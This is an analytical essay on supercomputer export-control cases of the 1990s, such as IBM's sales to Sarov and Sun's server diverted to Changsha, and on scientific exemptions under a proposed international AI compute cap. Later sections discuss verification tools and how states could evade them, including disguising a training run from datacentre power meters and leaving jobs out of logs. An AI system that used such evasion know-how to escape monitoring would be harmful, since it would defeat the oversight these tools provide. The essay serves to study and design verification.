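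In the summer of 1996 Russia's atomic energy minister also asked for a faster Convex machine. He said openly that it would help maintain the nuclear stockpile, but said that the computers already under review were for civilian work. The Commerce Department returned the applications for those computers without approving or denying them, which blocked the sales. It blamed "the inability of the United States Government to obtain adequate information" from the laboratories and the Russian government, in a statement quoted in Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*.

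Russian nuclear weapons laboratories got American computers anyway. Silicon Graphics sent four Challenge L systems to the laboratory at Snezhinsk in 1996, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The laboratory had promised to use them to model the atmosphere, the spread of radioactive pollution in water, and the safety of nuclear power plants. Silicon Graphics (1997) explained that, because of this promise, it had believed it didn't need a licence. Its chairman, Edward McCracken, admitted that staff had not asked the right questions before the sale, though the buyer's identity alone should have alerted them.

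According to the Justice Department's account, reprinted in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), the German government told IBM in May 1996 that it wouldn't approve the shipment of one large computer from Germany to Sarov. At about the same time, IBM's Moscow subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's purchasing agent. In September the subsidiary sold Ofort 16 smaller computers and two fast switches to connect them, for about $1.5 million, knowing that they were going to Sarov. A truck took them there in early October, and an IBM employee helped install them in November. A seventeenth computer, with related equipment worth about $600,000, followed in February 1997.

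IBM's headquarters heard a different story. According to court papers cited by Miller (1998), the Moscow office said the machines were for oil-field research.

Russian officials, not inspectors, revealed what the computers were for. Viktor Mikhailov, then the atomic energy minister, said in January 1997 that Russia would use them to keep its nuclear arsenal safe and reliable, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. He may have felt little need to hide this because Russia maintained that American negotiators had promised it supercomputers in return for signing the nuclear test ban. The Clinton administration denied making that promise.

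The IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty on 31 July 1998 and paid the maximum criminal and civil fines, $8.5 million and $171,000, which together were about four times the value of the sales. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges in 2003 and paid $1 million, plus $182,000 to settle civil charges that also covered other exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security also penalised the Russian middleman, Jet Infosystems. The computers it had moved were made abroad, but American rules still covered them because their manufacture used American technology. The bureau extended the same reasoning to supercomputer parts in 2022.

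The prosecutions established who bought the machines and what the sellers knew. Neither plea required anybody to show what the computers had calculated.

Russia refused to send the IBM machines back. In September 1999 the US Department of Energy announced a compromise under which 16 of them moved from the weapons institute at Sarov to a civilian "open computing center" in the same city. The department had spent about $1.2 million supporting the centre by the end of 2000, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). Both published accounts of the deal mention 16 computers, although IBM had sold 17.

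The move gave Americans a building they could enter, and GAO's own auditors visited Sarov, but it changed less about who used the computers. The centre's director told GAO that its part-time employees also worked on weapons at the weapons design institute. At the centre, they did civilian research under contract to Los Alamos, including computer modelling for the oil and gas industry and modelling of the strength of materials. An inspector there would have found the right machines doing civilian work, even though the people running them also worked on weapons elsewhere.

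### The server in Changsha

In December 1996 the Hong Kong reseller Automated Systems sold a Sun Microsystems server to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The server changed hands before delivery and went to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology instead in March 1997. The Cox Committee (1999), a US House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox that investigated China's acquisition of American military technology, describes the case in its chapter *High Performance Computers*.

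The accounts of the buyer and the computer's use were wrong at almost every stage. The reseller told Sun that the Changsha institute was a civilian college in "Wuhan Province", but Wuhan is a city, and Changsha is in Hunan. According to charges by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), Sun's Hong Kong office told American investigators at the end of March that the computer was for "city electricity". China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties. It later said that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was Yuanwang, a company belonging to the state commission for defence industry.

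The US government disagreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003) calls the institute a military end user that offers courses in missile and rocket technology.

It was probably NUDT under a civilian name. NUDT was called the Changsha Institute of Technology in the 1970s, after it moved to the city, and in 1997 it reported to the defence commission that owned Yuanwang. The trade ministry's odd claim would also make sense if no separate institute had that name. But none of these American documents mentions NUDT, so this identification is an inference. The civilian Changsha University of Science and Technology is a different institution, founded in 2003.

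China's trade ministry said the government would not help recover the server, but the server reached the United States on 6 November 1997. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, took the affair as proof that the safeguards worked. The Washington Examiner's *Guess Who’s Misusing a Computer?* objected that officials had investigated only because congressional committees asked them to. Officials still acted quickly. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Automated Systems, Ltd. Charging Letter* dates the delivery to about 19 March, and Sun's office was already answering questions twelve days later.

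Officials found the diversion by asking who the buyer was, but they don't seem to have learned what the server was used for during its roughly seven months in Changsha. In 2003 Sun and two subsidiaries paid $291,000 to settle charges over this export, two servers for the Egyptian army and various breaches of licence conditions. One charge was that Sun had altered a certificate verifying an end user and given the false version to investigators.

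### Notice before delivery, visits after it

Congress responded to the Russian and Chinese cases in a defence law of November 1997. The law set a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, the measure export officials then used. By a rough conversion, one Nvidia H200 chip is over 30,000 times as fast as a computer at that threshold.

Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above that speed to any country on a list that included China, India and Russia. Five agencies then had ten days to demand a licence. The department had to check each computer after delivery. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* counted 938 proposed exports.

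Officials had only ten days to investigate a foreign company. A Defense Department study quoted by the Cox Committee found that they assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. A military institute could therefore pass the check by using a name they didn't recognise.

The visits required China's consent, which it had refused since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to allow them, but American requests were not binding, and China would decide whether and when each visit took place. A Chinese ministry would do the inspecting, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation. No visit could happen more than six months after a computer arrived, so a buyer could wait until then and move the machine without risking a visit.

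The Cox Committee called the agreement useless. Iain Baird, a Commerce Department official, described it more favourably, saying that the Chinese ministry carried out the checks while the American commercial attaché watched. But by November 1998 the department had completed one check in China and had one more pending. The committee estimated that China might have received 603 American computers of this class since 1996. The agreement did not cover most of them, because they had arrived before it was made or had gone to civilian buyers without a licence. The Chinese office that would have issued the necessary certificates reportedly had five staff.

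### What visitors could see

More visits would have revealed little about how the computers were used. GAO reported in September 1998 that a visit established only that a computer was physically present. Officials at the American weapons laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing, and the visiting officials had no special training in computers. A machine's internal records could reveal more, but checking them was expensive and intrusive and required expert analysis.

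Licences for sensitive buyers often set stricter conditions, such as requiring the buyer to restrict access, keep logs, accept short-notice inspections, or let Americans monitor the machine remotely. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, had made no short-notice visits, and monitored no computers remotely. They left the exporter to check compliance, although it had a commercial interest in not finding a problem.

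The table compares what outsiders learned in each case.

| Machine | Promised use | Was it there? | Who used it? | What did it compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray, New Delhi | Monsoon forecasting | Yes, under American security | Mostly controlled | Presumably forecasts |
| IBM, Sarov | Oil-field research | Yes, an IBM employee helped install it | A weapons laboratory | Stockpile work, according to the minister |
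| Silicon Graphics, Snezhinsk | Pollution and reactor safety | Yes, by the seller's admission | A weapons laboratory | Never publicly established |
| Sun, Changsha | Education and research | No, it had gone to another buyer | A military institute | Never publicly established |

People at the site supplied the answers only in New Delhi. In the other three cases, the answers came from the sellers, embassy enquiries or Russian officials.

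The Cox Committee describes four ways to check the computing itself that American engineers were developing in 1994. One was an operating system that would run only approved programs, and another was a sealed recorder like an aircraft's black box. The third was software that would stop the computer unless the manufacturer renewed it at fixed intervals, and the fourth was a set of automated tools that would search activity logs for suspicious jobs. An approved list of programs suits a weather office, which runs the same few programs for years, much better than a university, where users write new ones every day. None of these methods had proved cheap, sensitive and hard to defeat, and experts doubted that buyers and sellers would adopt them widely.

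The committee judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. It also wrote that, without verification, the United States had "no means of determining" how a Chinese organisation used any particular machine. The judgement can't have come from visits, but the two statements are compatible because intelligence can show that a weapons programme uses fast computers without tracing which ones.

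Five years later GAO found much the same weaknesses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reports that Commerce approved 26,340 licences for dual-use goods of all kinds in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Commerce made 428 visits over the same period, according to the Arms Control Association's *Dual-Use Exports Largely Go Unchecked*. The visits equal 1.6 percent of the number of licences, or about 6 percent of the nearly 7,700 for exports to countries of concern.

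Nearly every licence had conditions, but visiting officials often did not check whether buyers met them and lacked the technical training to do so, according to FreightWaves' summary of the GAO report. China still limited access to buyers' sites. GAO also found that the results of these visits had little influence on later licensing decisions, which gave buyers less reason to cooperate.

### Why the thresholds kept moving

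The 1997 law relied on a speed threshold that ordinary computers soon exceeded. In 1993, American rules treated any machine above 195 MTOPS as a high-performance computer. In 1995, the government announced new limits for countries such as Russia and China: 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. In July 1999, it proposed raising these to 6,500 and 12,300. Congress's notification requirement remained in force through several such changes but lapsed in March 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

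The US government raised its licensing limit mainly because fast processors were getting cheaper. *China Exploits U.S. Computer Advances* (Laris, 1999) describes an American supercomputer at the Institute of Geology in Beijing that had cost more than $300,000 and was bigger than a van. The institute had replaced it with a $20,000 desktop-sized Sun machine that was 562 times as fast, which meant more than 8,000 times as much speed per dollar. Under the old limit, the government would soon have had to license exports of ordinary office equipment. American manufacturers also lobbied for higher limits, because China's market for personal computers and workstations was worth far more to them than its market for supercomputers.

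Buyers could also link slower computers to make a fast one, as Sarov did with 16 machines. The Defense Department warned that a buyer could declare a computer just below the limit and later add processors that were each too slow to require notice. China could also build its own machines with Western microprocessors. The Galaxy III, which it unveiled in 1997, reached 10,000 MTOPS this way.

The limits were not firmly linked to weapons work. The Cox Committee thought that machines of 2,000 MTOPS could be useful for it, but that a complete three-dimensional simulation of a warhead needed a million MTOPS or more, about a hundred times the speed of the fastest computers the United States had licensed for China. A commissioned study from Stanford University had looked at what governments could still control. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that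 computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. Critics thought the study's evidence was thin, but it was sensible to ask what could be controlled, since a limit has little effect if buyers can easily get faster computers elsewhere.

The 2022 supercomputer rule has the same weakness in a different form. BIS has not changed its limit as chips have become faster, so far fewer chips are now enough to reach it. As a result, the government has to monitor a growing number of ordinary machines, whereas in the 1990s it raised its limits and could no longer monitor some of the machines it had once tracked.

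### Blocked checks since 2022

In October 2022, on the day it issued the supercomputer rule, BIS also introduced penalties for companies whose governments block checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins moving the company to its Unverified List, which names buyers whose good faith it could not confirm. Exporters can't use licence exceptions for those buyers and must get a signed statement from them. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can begin the process of putting the company on the Entity List, and the company can lose its American suppliers as a result.

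The threat seems to have had some effect. BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that same day. China's commerce ministry then allowed some visits, and in December BIS took about two dozen Chinese names off the list. It removed 27 more in August 2023. Russia kept refusing, and BIS moved several Russian companies to the Entity List. These visits could show that a company existed and had the goods it had declared, which is useful against front companies, but they didn't require anyone to open a computer's files.

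The policy gives Washington almost no leverage over the Chinese supercomputing centres. BIS can't threaten the seven centres with a listing because they are already listed, and few licensed shipments are available to inspect because licence applications face a presumption of denial. BIS did not mention a visit in any of its published grounds for listing them.

The penalty also weakened in 2025 and 2026. Koren and Spicher counted no additions to the Entity List between October 2025 and late June 2026, so no Chinese company was listed in that period over a blocked check or for any other reason. BIS doesn't publish its visits site by site, so outsiders can't tell how many Chinese computing sites its officials visited in those two years, or whether China refused any requests.

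Newer American rules rely more on checks that don't need China's permission. The January 2026 policy on H200 chips requires a third party in the United States to test the chips before export. Testing can confirm what a chip can do, but not where it ends up. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes suppliers responsible for knowing whether a data centre will serve Chinese companies. Its exemption for systems that recommend products and videos depends on what the chips compute, and suppliers will usually have to rely on the customer's account of that.

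Buyers still give reassuring descriptions of how they will use the hardware. Northwestern Polytechnical University, the military research university in Xi'an, named its management school as the user of its two H200s, and nobody has publicly reported a visit to check. The Shenzhen centre's LineShine uses Chinese processors, so Washington has no sale to which it could attach conditions.

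## Why might a state distrust another's scientific exemption under a compute cap?

Under a compute cap, China and the United States would each declare some of their machines to be for research and ask the other to exempt them from the limit. Each government would have two separate worries about the other's exemptions.

A state might suspect its rival of using exempt machines to train an AI model that the agreement forbids, which would break the cap. It might also suspect the rival of using them for weapons work, which might not break the agreement, because simulating a warhead doesn't train an AI model. But a government that believes its rival designs warheads on "scientific" computers is unlikely to want to sign a treaty that exempts them as harmless.

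A government could be sure that a foreign centre trains no forbidden models and still object to exempting it, because the same evidence may not show whether the centre does weapons work. Inspectors can look for hidden training by its enormous amount of fairly recognisable arithmetic. To find weapons work, they have to work out what object a simulation describes, which is much harder.

### Why a refusal proves little

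The obvious remedy is to send inspectors, but a refusal to admit them is hard to interpret, for the following reasons:

1. Some users of a shared scientific centre do secret military work.
2. To rule out hidden training, foreign inspectors need to see job records, programs and perhaps data.
3. The same material would show them the military work.
4. The centre's government therefore keeps the inspectors out, even if nobody there has trained a forbidden model.
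5. A government that is hiding a training run keeps them out too.

Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of cheating when honest states also refuse often. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival is cheating at 10 percent, and a cheat always refuses. If honest states refuse 5 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 69 percent. If they refuse 90 percent of the time because they have weapons work to protect, the probability rises only to 11 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how military users can make an inspection request almost useless as a test for cheating.

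Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to a rule from nuclear non-proliferation. States could presume that a party that won't cooperate has broken the agreement, or they could make refusal a violation. Either approach would punish honest states that have secrets, but it would also give them a reason to move users who work on weapons elsewhere before the agreement began. Refusing after it began would then be much better evidence of cheating. A state that couldn't move those users might not sign.

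Both governments have reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. El Capitan and its unclassified sister system, Tuolumne, are at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and American officials would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors there even if Tuolumne ran only astronomy jobs. If the leaked Tianjin files are genuine, that centre held secret weapons data, which gives Chinese officials a reason unrelated to AI to exclude foreigners. As far as the public record shows, the Chinese difficulty is that civilian and military users share machines, whereas the American one is mostly the location of the open machines. Chinese officials might also fear that Washington would use an inspector's findings to justify another listing.

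### What a tenth of an exempt pool could train

Suppose a state exempts 20,000 AI accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and secretly diverts 2,000 of them to AI training for a year. Training programs never keep chips fully busy, so assume 40 percent use. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly reach about 50 percent. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is

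2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

Scientific machines of this size already exist. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, close to the assumed speed. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives the 16-bit speed of JUPITER, the German exascale machine, as 23,300 petaflops, equal to about 23,600 H100s. Alps, in Switzerland, equals about 10,800 H100s.

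A total of 2.5 × 10^25 operations exceeds some proposed and existing thresholds but not others. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Existing laws have higher thresholds, which trigger duties rather than bans. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26.

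| Threshold | Operations | Time for 2,000 diverted accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10^22 | 3.5 hours |
| MIRI draft, ban | 10^24 | 14.5 days |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 145 days |
| California law | 10^26 | 4 years |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, whose thresholds range from 10^22 to 10^27. Under a treaty with a limit of 10^27, states could ignore the diverted tenth. Under MIRI's draft, the same accelerators would exceed the ban's threshold 25 times over in a year.

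The resulting model wouldn't match the best current ones, which took far more computation. But Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024, took 3 × 10^24 operations, so the diverted accelerators could train eight such models in a year. They also cite a trend in which better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, in two years 2.5 × 10^25 operations would achieve as much as about 2.3 × 10^26 do now.

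France has already openly trained a language model on a scientific machine. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes a three-month run on Jean Zay, a national research computer with 1,456 H100s in its newest section. The run took 574,564 chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of what that section supplies in a year. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per word fragment. With 7 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion fragments, the run used about 10^23 operations, well inside MIRI's monitored range. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, the same chip-hours could have supplied 8 × 10^23 operations, just below MIRI's ban threshold.

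### How good are scientific machines at AI?

A scientist might object that a computer built for physics is a poor tool for training AI, and LineShine is the best example. The mixed-precision test solves a system of equations mostly with low-precision numbers, then corrects the answer to double-precision accuracy. Machines with more low-precision circuitry score higher on it relative to their ordinary Linpack scores. The table uses TOP500's June 2026 figures.

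| Machine | Double precision, exaflops | Mixed precision, exaflops | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |

CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese technology company SoftBank, had the largest gain of any machine on the list, at 24.4 times. LineShine's designers clearly didn't build it mainly for AI.

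Despite the small gain, LineShine's mixed-precision score still equals the nominal speed of about 8,000 H100s. The machine has also been used to train AI. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes an 11.5-billion-parameter model, trained on LineShine, that predicts the forces between atoms. Training ran at 1.2 exaflops in single precision, 24 percent of the machine's theoretical peak. At that speed, the whole machine would take under ten days to perform 10^24 operations, a little over three months for 10^25, and more than two and a half years for 10^26.

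Those times are only a rough guide to language models. A model of atoms needs single precision and an unusual kind of training calculation, whereas language models are trained with lower-precision numbers and different software. LineShine might therefore train a language model faster than those times suggest, or more slowly if its memory and software are poorly suited to the task.

The most worrying exempt machines would be those built on AI accelerators, such as JUPITER or the second exascale computer in the atomic-model paper, a Chinese system with about 45,000 accelerators. The atomic model ran at 1.0 exaflops on that system, a little slower than on LineShine, but a language model could make more use of any low-precision circuits in the accelerators. A machine like LineShine would be worrying under a low threshold but much less so under a high one. An old machine without accelerators,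 such as TaihuLight, hardly matters, because at 24 percent of its peak it would need about 13 months to perform 10^24 operations.

The atomic model also raises a problem that better hardware rules can't solve, because materials scientists now train AI models as part of their ordinary research. Lu Yutong, who directs the Shenzhen centre, co-wrote the paper. Inspectors who found AI training on an exempt machine would still have to establish what the model was for. Forbidding all AI under a scientific exemption would exclude a growing share of science, but allowing AI for science would make it easier for a state to pass off prohibited training as research.

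### What the published proposals do about science

MIRI's draft has no general scientific exemption. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and they list "every supercomputer" as an example. LineShine has about 500 times that much computing power. The draft would still allow a supercomputer to run climate models, because it restricts AI training and certain AI research rather than computing in general.

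The draft also encourages narrow scientific uses of AI, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. The agreement's technical body could approve exceptions for activities it considers safe, even above 10^24 operations, where the ban begins. But any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could withhold it. Under this rule, France would have needed permission from Washington and Beijing to train Lucie.

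Other writers leave out some scientific machines because of their chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a definition based on American export controls could exclude most general-purpose processors (CPUs) from monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave CPUs out of their analysis, and say more research is needed on whether these chips could be used for violations. That question matters for LineShine, which consists entirely of CPUs. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by measuring a cluster's total computing power, regardless of chip type.

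Baker and colleagues consider what to do when a data centre full of AI chips runs something other than AI. The operator could move the job to CPUs, or do the task with a neural network so that inspectors could check it as an AI job. Inspectors could also use a checking method designed for that kind of calculation, classify the job from its code or its pattern of data movement, or look at the work directly if it isn't sensitive. Direct inspection would suit most university research, but it wouldn't work for a weapons simulation or an unpublished aircraft design.

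MIRI's draft allows lighter inspection of military sites, with more automation and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies and armed forces won't want any monitoring, and they admit that treating some sites differently could look unfair. Lighter inspection would also give a cheating state an incentive to call a site sensitive. They still want enough information from such sites to rule out dangerous AI activities, but don't specify how much.

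### What a power meter can show

Inspectors would need to see much less if they could recognise AI training from outside the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a meter on the facility's electricity supply. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in step. The team's software tracks this rhythm even when its timing drifts.

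In simulations where the operator hid nothing, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The team then tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. The strongest form of this tactic hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day.

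In small-scale tests, the disguise also required the operator to use 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. With that overhead, the 2.5 × 10^25 operations in the diversion example would achieve only as much as 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25 undisguised operations, which is still at least seven times MIRI's limit.

The results don't transfer easily to a scientific centre. The simulations compared training with AI models answering users' requests, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other workloads with a similar cycle also set off the detector. Fluid simulations also alternate between calculating and exchanging data. Livermore's fluid-mixing calculation ran at about four steps a second, above the detector's search range of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. With more zones on each node, the same program would slow into that range and might look like AI training.

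The simulated training run also drew 90 percent of the AI computers' peak power. In the diversion example, the hidden run uses a tenth of the accelerators while scientists use the rest. A single meter on the main cable might not detect the hidden run, though a meter on each row of racks would probably help.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular modelling. Measurements nearer the chips can do better. In an experiment cited by Kimpson and colleagues, a probe on a chip's power cable distinguished training from other AI work and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. But somebody would have to install those probes inside the servers, and a government with military users would want to refuse that access.

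### What nuclear and chemical treaties exempt

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but it also obliges states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Negotiators of a compute cap could similarly let scientific machines exceed a limit while requiring their owners to declare them and admit inspectors.

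A promise of peaceful use doesn't guarantee it. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The treaty's standard inspection agreement also lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. Weapons work under a compute cap raises a similar problem, because the stated activity is allowed but other states can't see whether the same resources are also being used for something else.

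Computing would be harder to inspect than uranium, which inspectors can seal, film and weigh again a year later. An hour of chip use leaves no trace except in the operator's records.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an exemption that lets a state hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It also lets a state protect unrelated secrets during a surprise inspection, for instance by covering equipment or logging off its computers. Chemical inspectors can still take samples when the computers are logged off, but inspectors can't check compute use that way.

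The need to protect civilian secrets can also block an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The car makers and shipbuilders that use the Guangzhou centre might well object to inspections for the same reason.

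### Six ways to write the exemption

| Design | Hidden training | Weapons work | Secrets exposed | Cost to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Addressed, if monitoring works | Still possible, but without special status | Potentially any user's code | Permits and competition for capped chips |
| Small counted quota | Addressed, if the count is right | Loosely limited | Number and location of chips | High for large machines |
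| Hardware unsuited to AI | Slowed | Made easier | Chip design | Loss of AI methods |
| Separate civil and military sites | Addressed at the civil site | Moved out of the exemption | Existence and size of military machines | Duplicate machines |
| Logged workloads | Addressed, if the logs are complete | Partly addressed | Programs, data and designs | Paperwork and lost industrial users |
| Jointly run centres | Addressed at that centre | Addressed at that centre | Little, if secret users stay away | Less independence |

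MIRI's approach of having no exemption is the simplest, and it spares states from arguing about what counts as science. How much it burdens scientists depends on what the cap limits. If it limits training runs, a typhoon forecaster loses little apart from privacy. If it limits the total number of chips a state may hold, the forecaster has to compete for them with AI companies and with weapons laboratories that can claim a national emergency.

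A quota could be small enough that a state couldn't break the cap even by diverting every exempt chip. One accelerator in the earlier example performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations a year, so a state could exempt 79 of them and stay below 10^24 operations a year, 793 and stay below 10^25, or about 7,900 and stay below 10^26. Inspectors would only have to count chips, so inspections would expose very little. But Jean Zay's newest section is nearly twice the size of the 793-chip quota, and JUPITER is about three times the size of the largest. The quota would also have to shrink as training methods improved. It wouldn't stop weapons work either, since Livermore still buys fairly small clusters for its stockpile.

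Exempting only hardware that is bad at AI would favour chips with fast double precision and little low-precision circuitry. Such chips are safer under an AI cap, but they are also what a warhead designer wants. LineShine would be a natural candidate for the exemption, and a rival worried about weapons would have more reason to resist exempting it. Foreign engineers would also need to test the chips. MIRI's draft includes a softer version, in which the technical body could restrict the precision of a machine's arithmetic to separate AI from other work. Under either approach, scientists who combine simulation with AI would lose a useful tool.

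If a state moved its weapons users to military sites, it could open its civil centres to inspection without exposing weapons work. A refusal to open one would then be informative again. The military machines would need a separate check, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a model. Scher and colleagues describe how its inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles, but could not enter the factories. The equivalent for a computing centre would be an external power meter and a count of arriving chips.

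Putting civil and military supercomputers at separate sites would be a burden for the United States too, because Livermore and Los Alamos each have both open and classified machines. It also wouldn't stop people from working at both sites, so a rival could suspect that the staff of any civil centre near a weapons institute also worked on weapons, as they did at Sarov.

Logged workloads would give inspectors the most information. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator records every job and inspectors rerun short segments of some on computers that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a cluster's network traffic, so that an operator can't simply leave a job out of the log. The operator has to account for enough of the computing that the rest is too small for a forbidden run. For the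 pool of 20,000 accelerators, that means 99.6 percent of the year's computing if the limit is 10^24, 96 percent if it is 10^25, and 60 percent if it is 10^26.

A centre with thousands of users who write their own programs probably could not meet the strictest of these figures. Reruns could also produce false alarms. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and in a weather model small differences soon grow. Inspectors would have to compare short segments and accept a margin of error.

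The logs would be less useful for detecting weapons work. Inspectors would need the input files, and someone to question about them, to find out what a simulated shape represents. If inspectors could see those files, companies that send confidential designs to a shared centre would probably take them elsewhere.

A jointly run centre would put operators from both countries in the same control room. This would make it hard for either country to run a secret training job there, and neither would bring its warhead data. A joint centre would not verify what each state did with its machines at home, so it makes sense only if the exemption is limited to joint centres. Scientists would then have to share one queue, and either government might withdraw. A centre in China would need special licences or a change in American law, because exporters currently face a presumption of denial for parts for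 a large supercomputer there. A third country such as Switzerland would be an easier location, although the 2026 rule on remote access could still apply if Chinese companies used the machine heavily.
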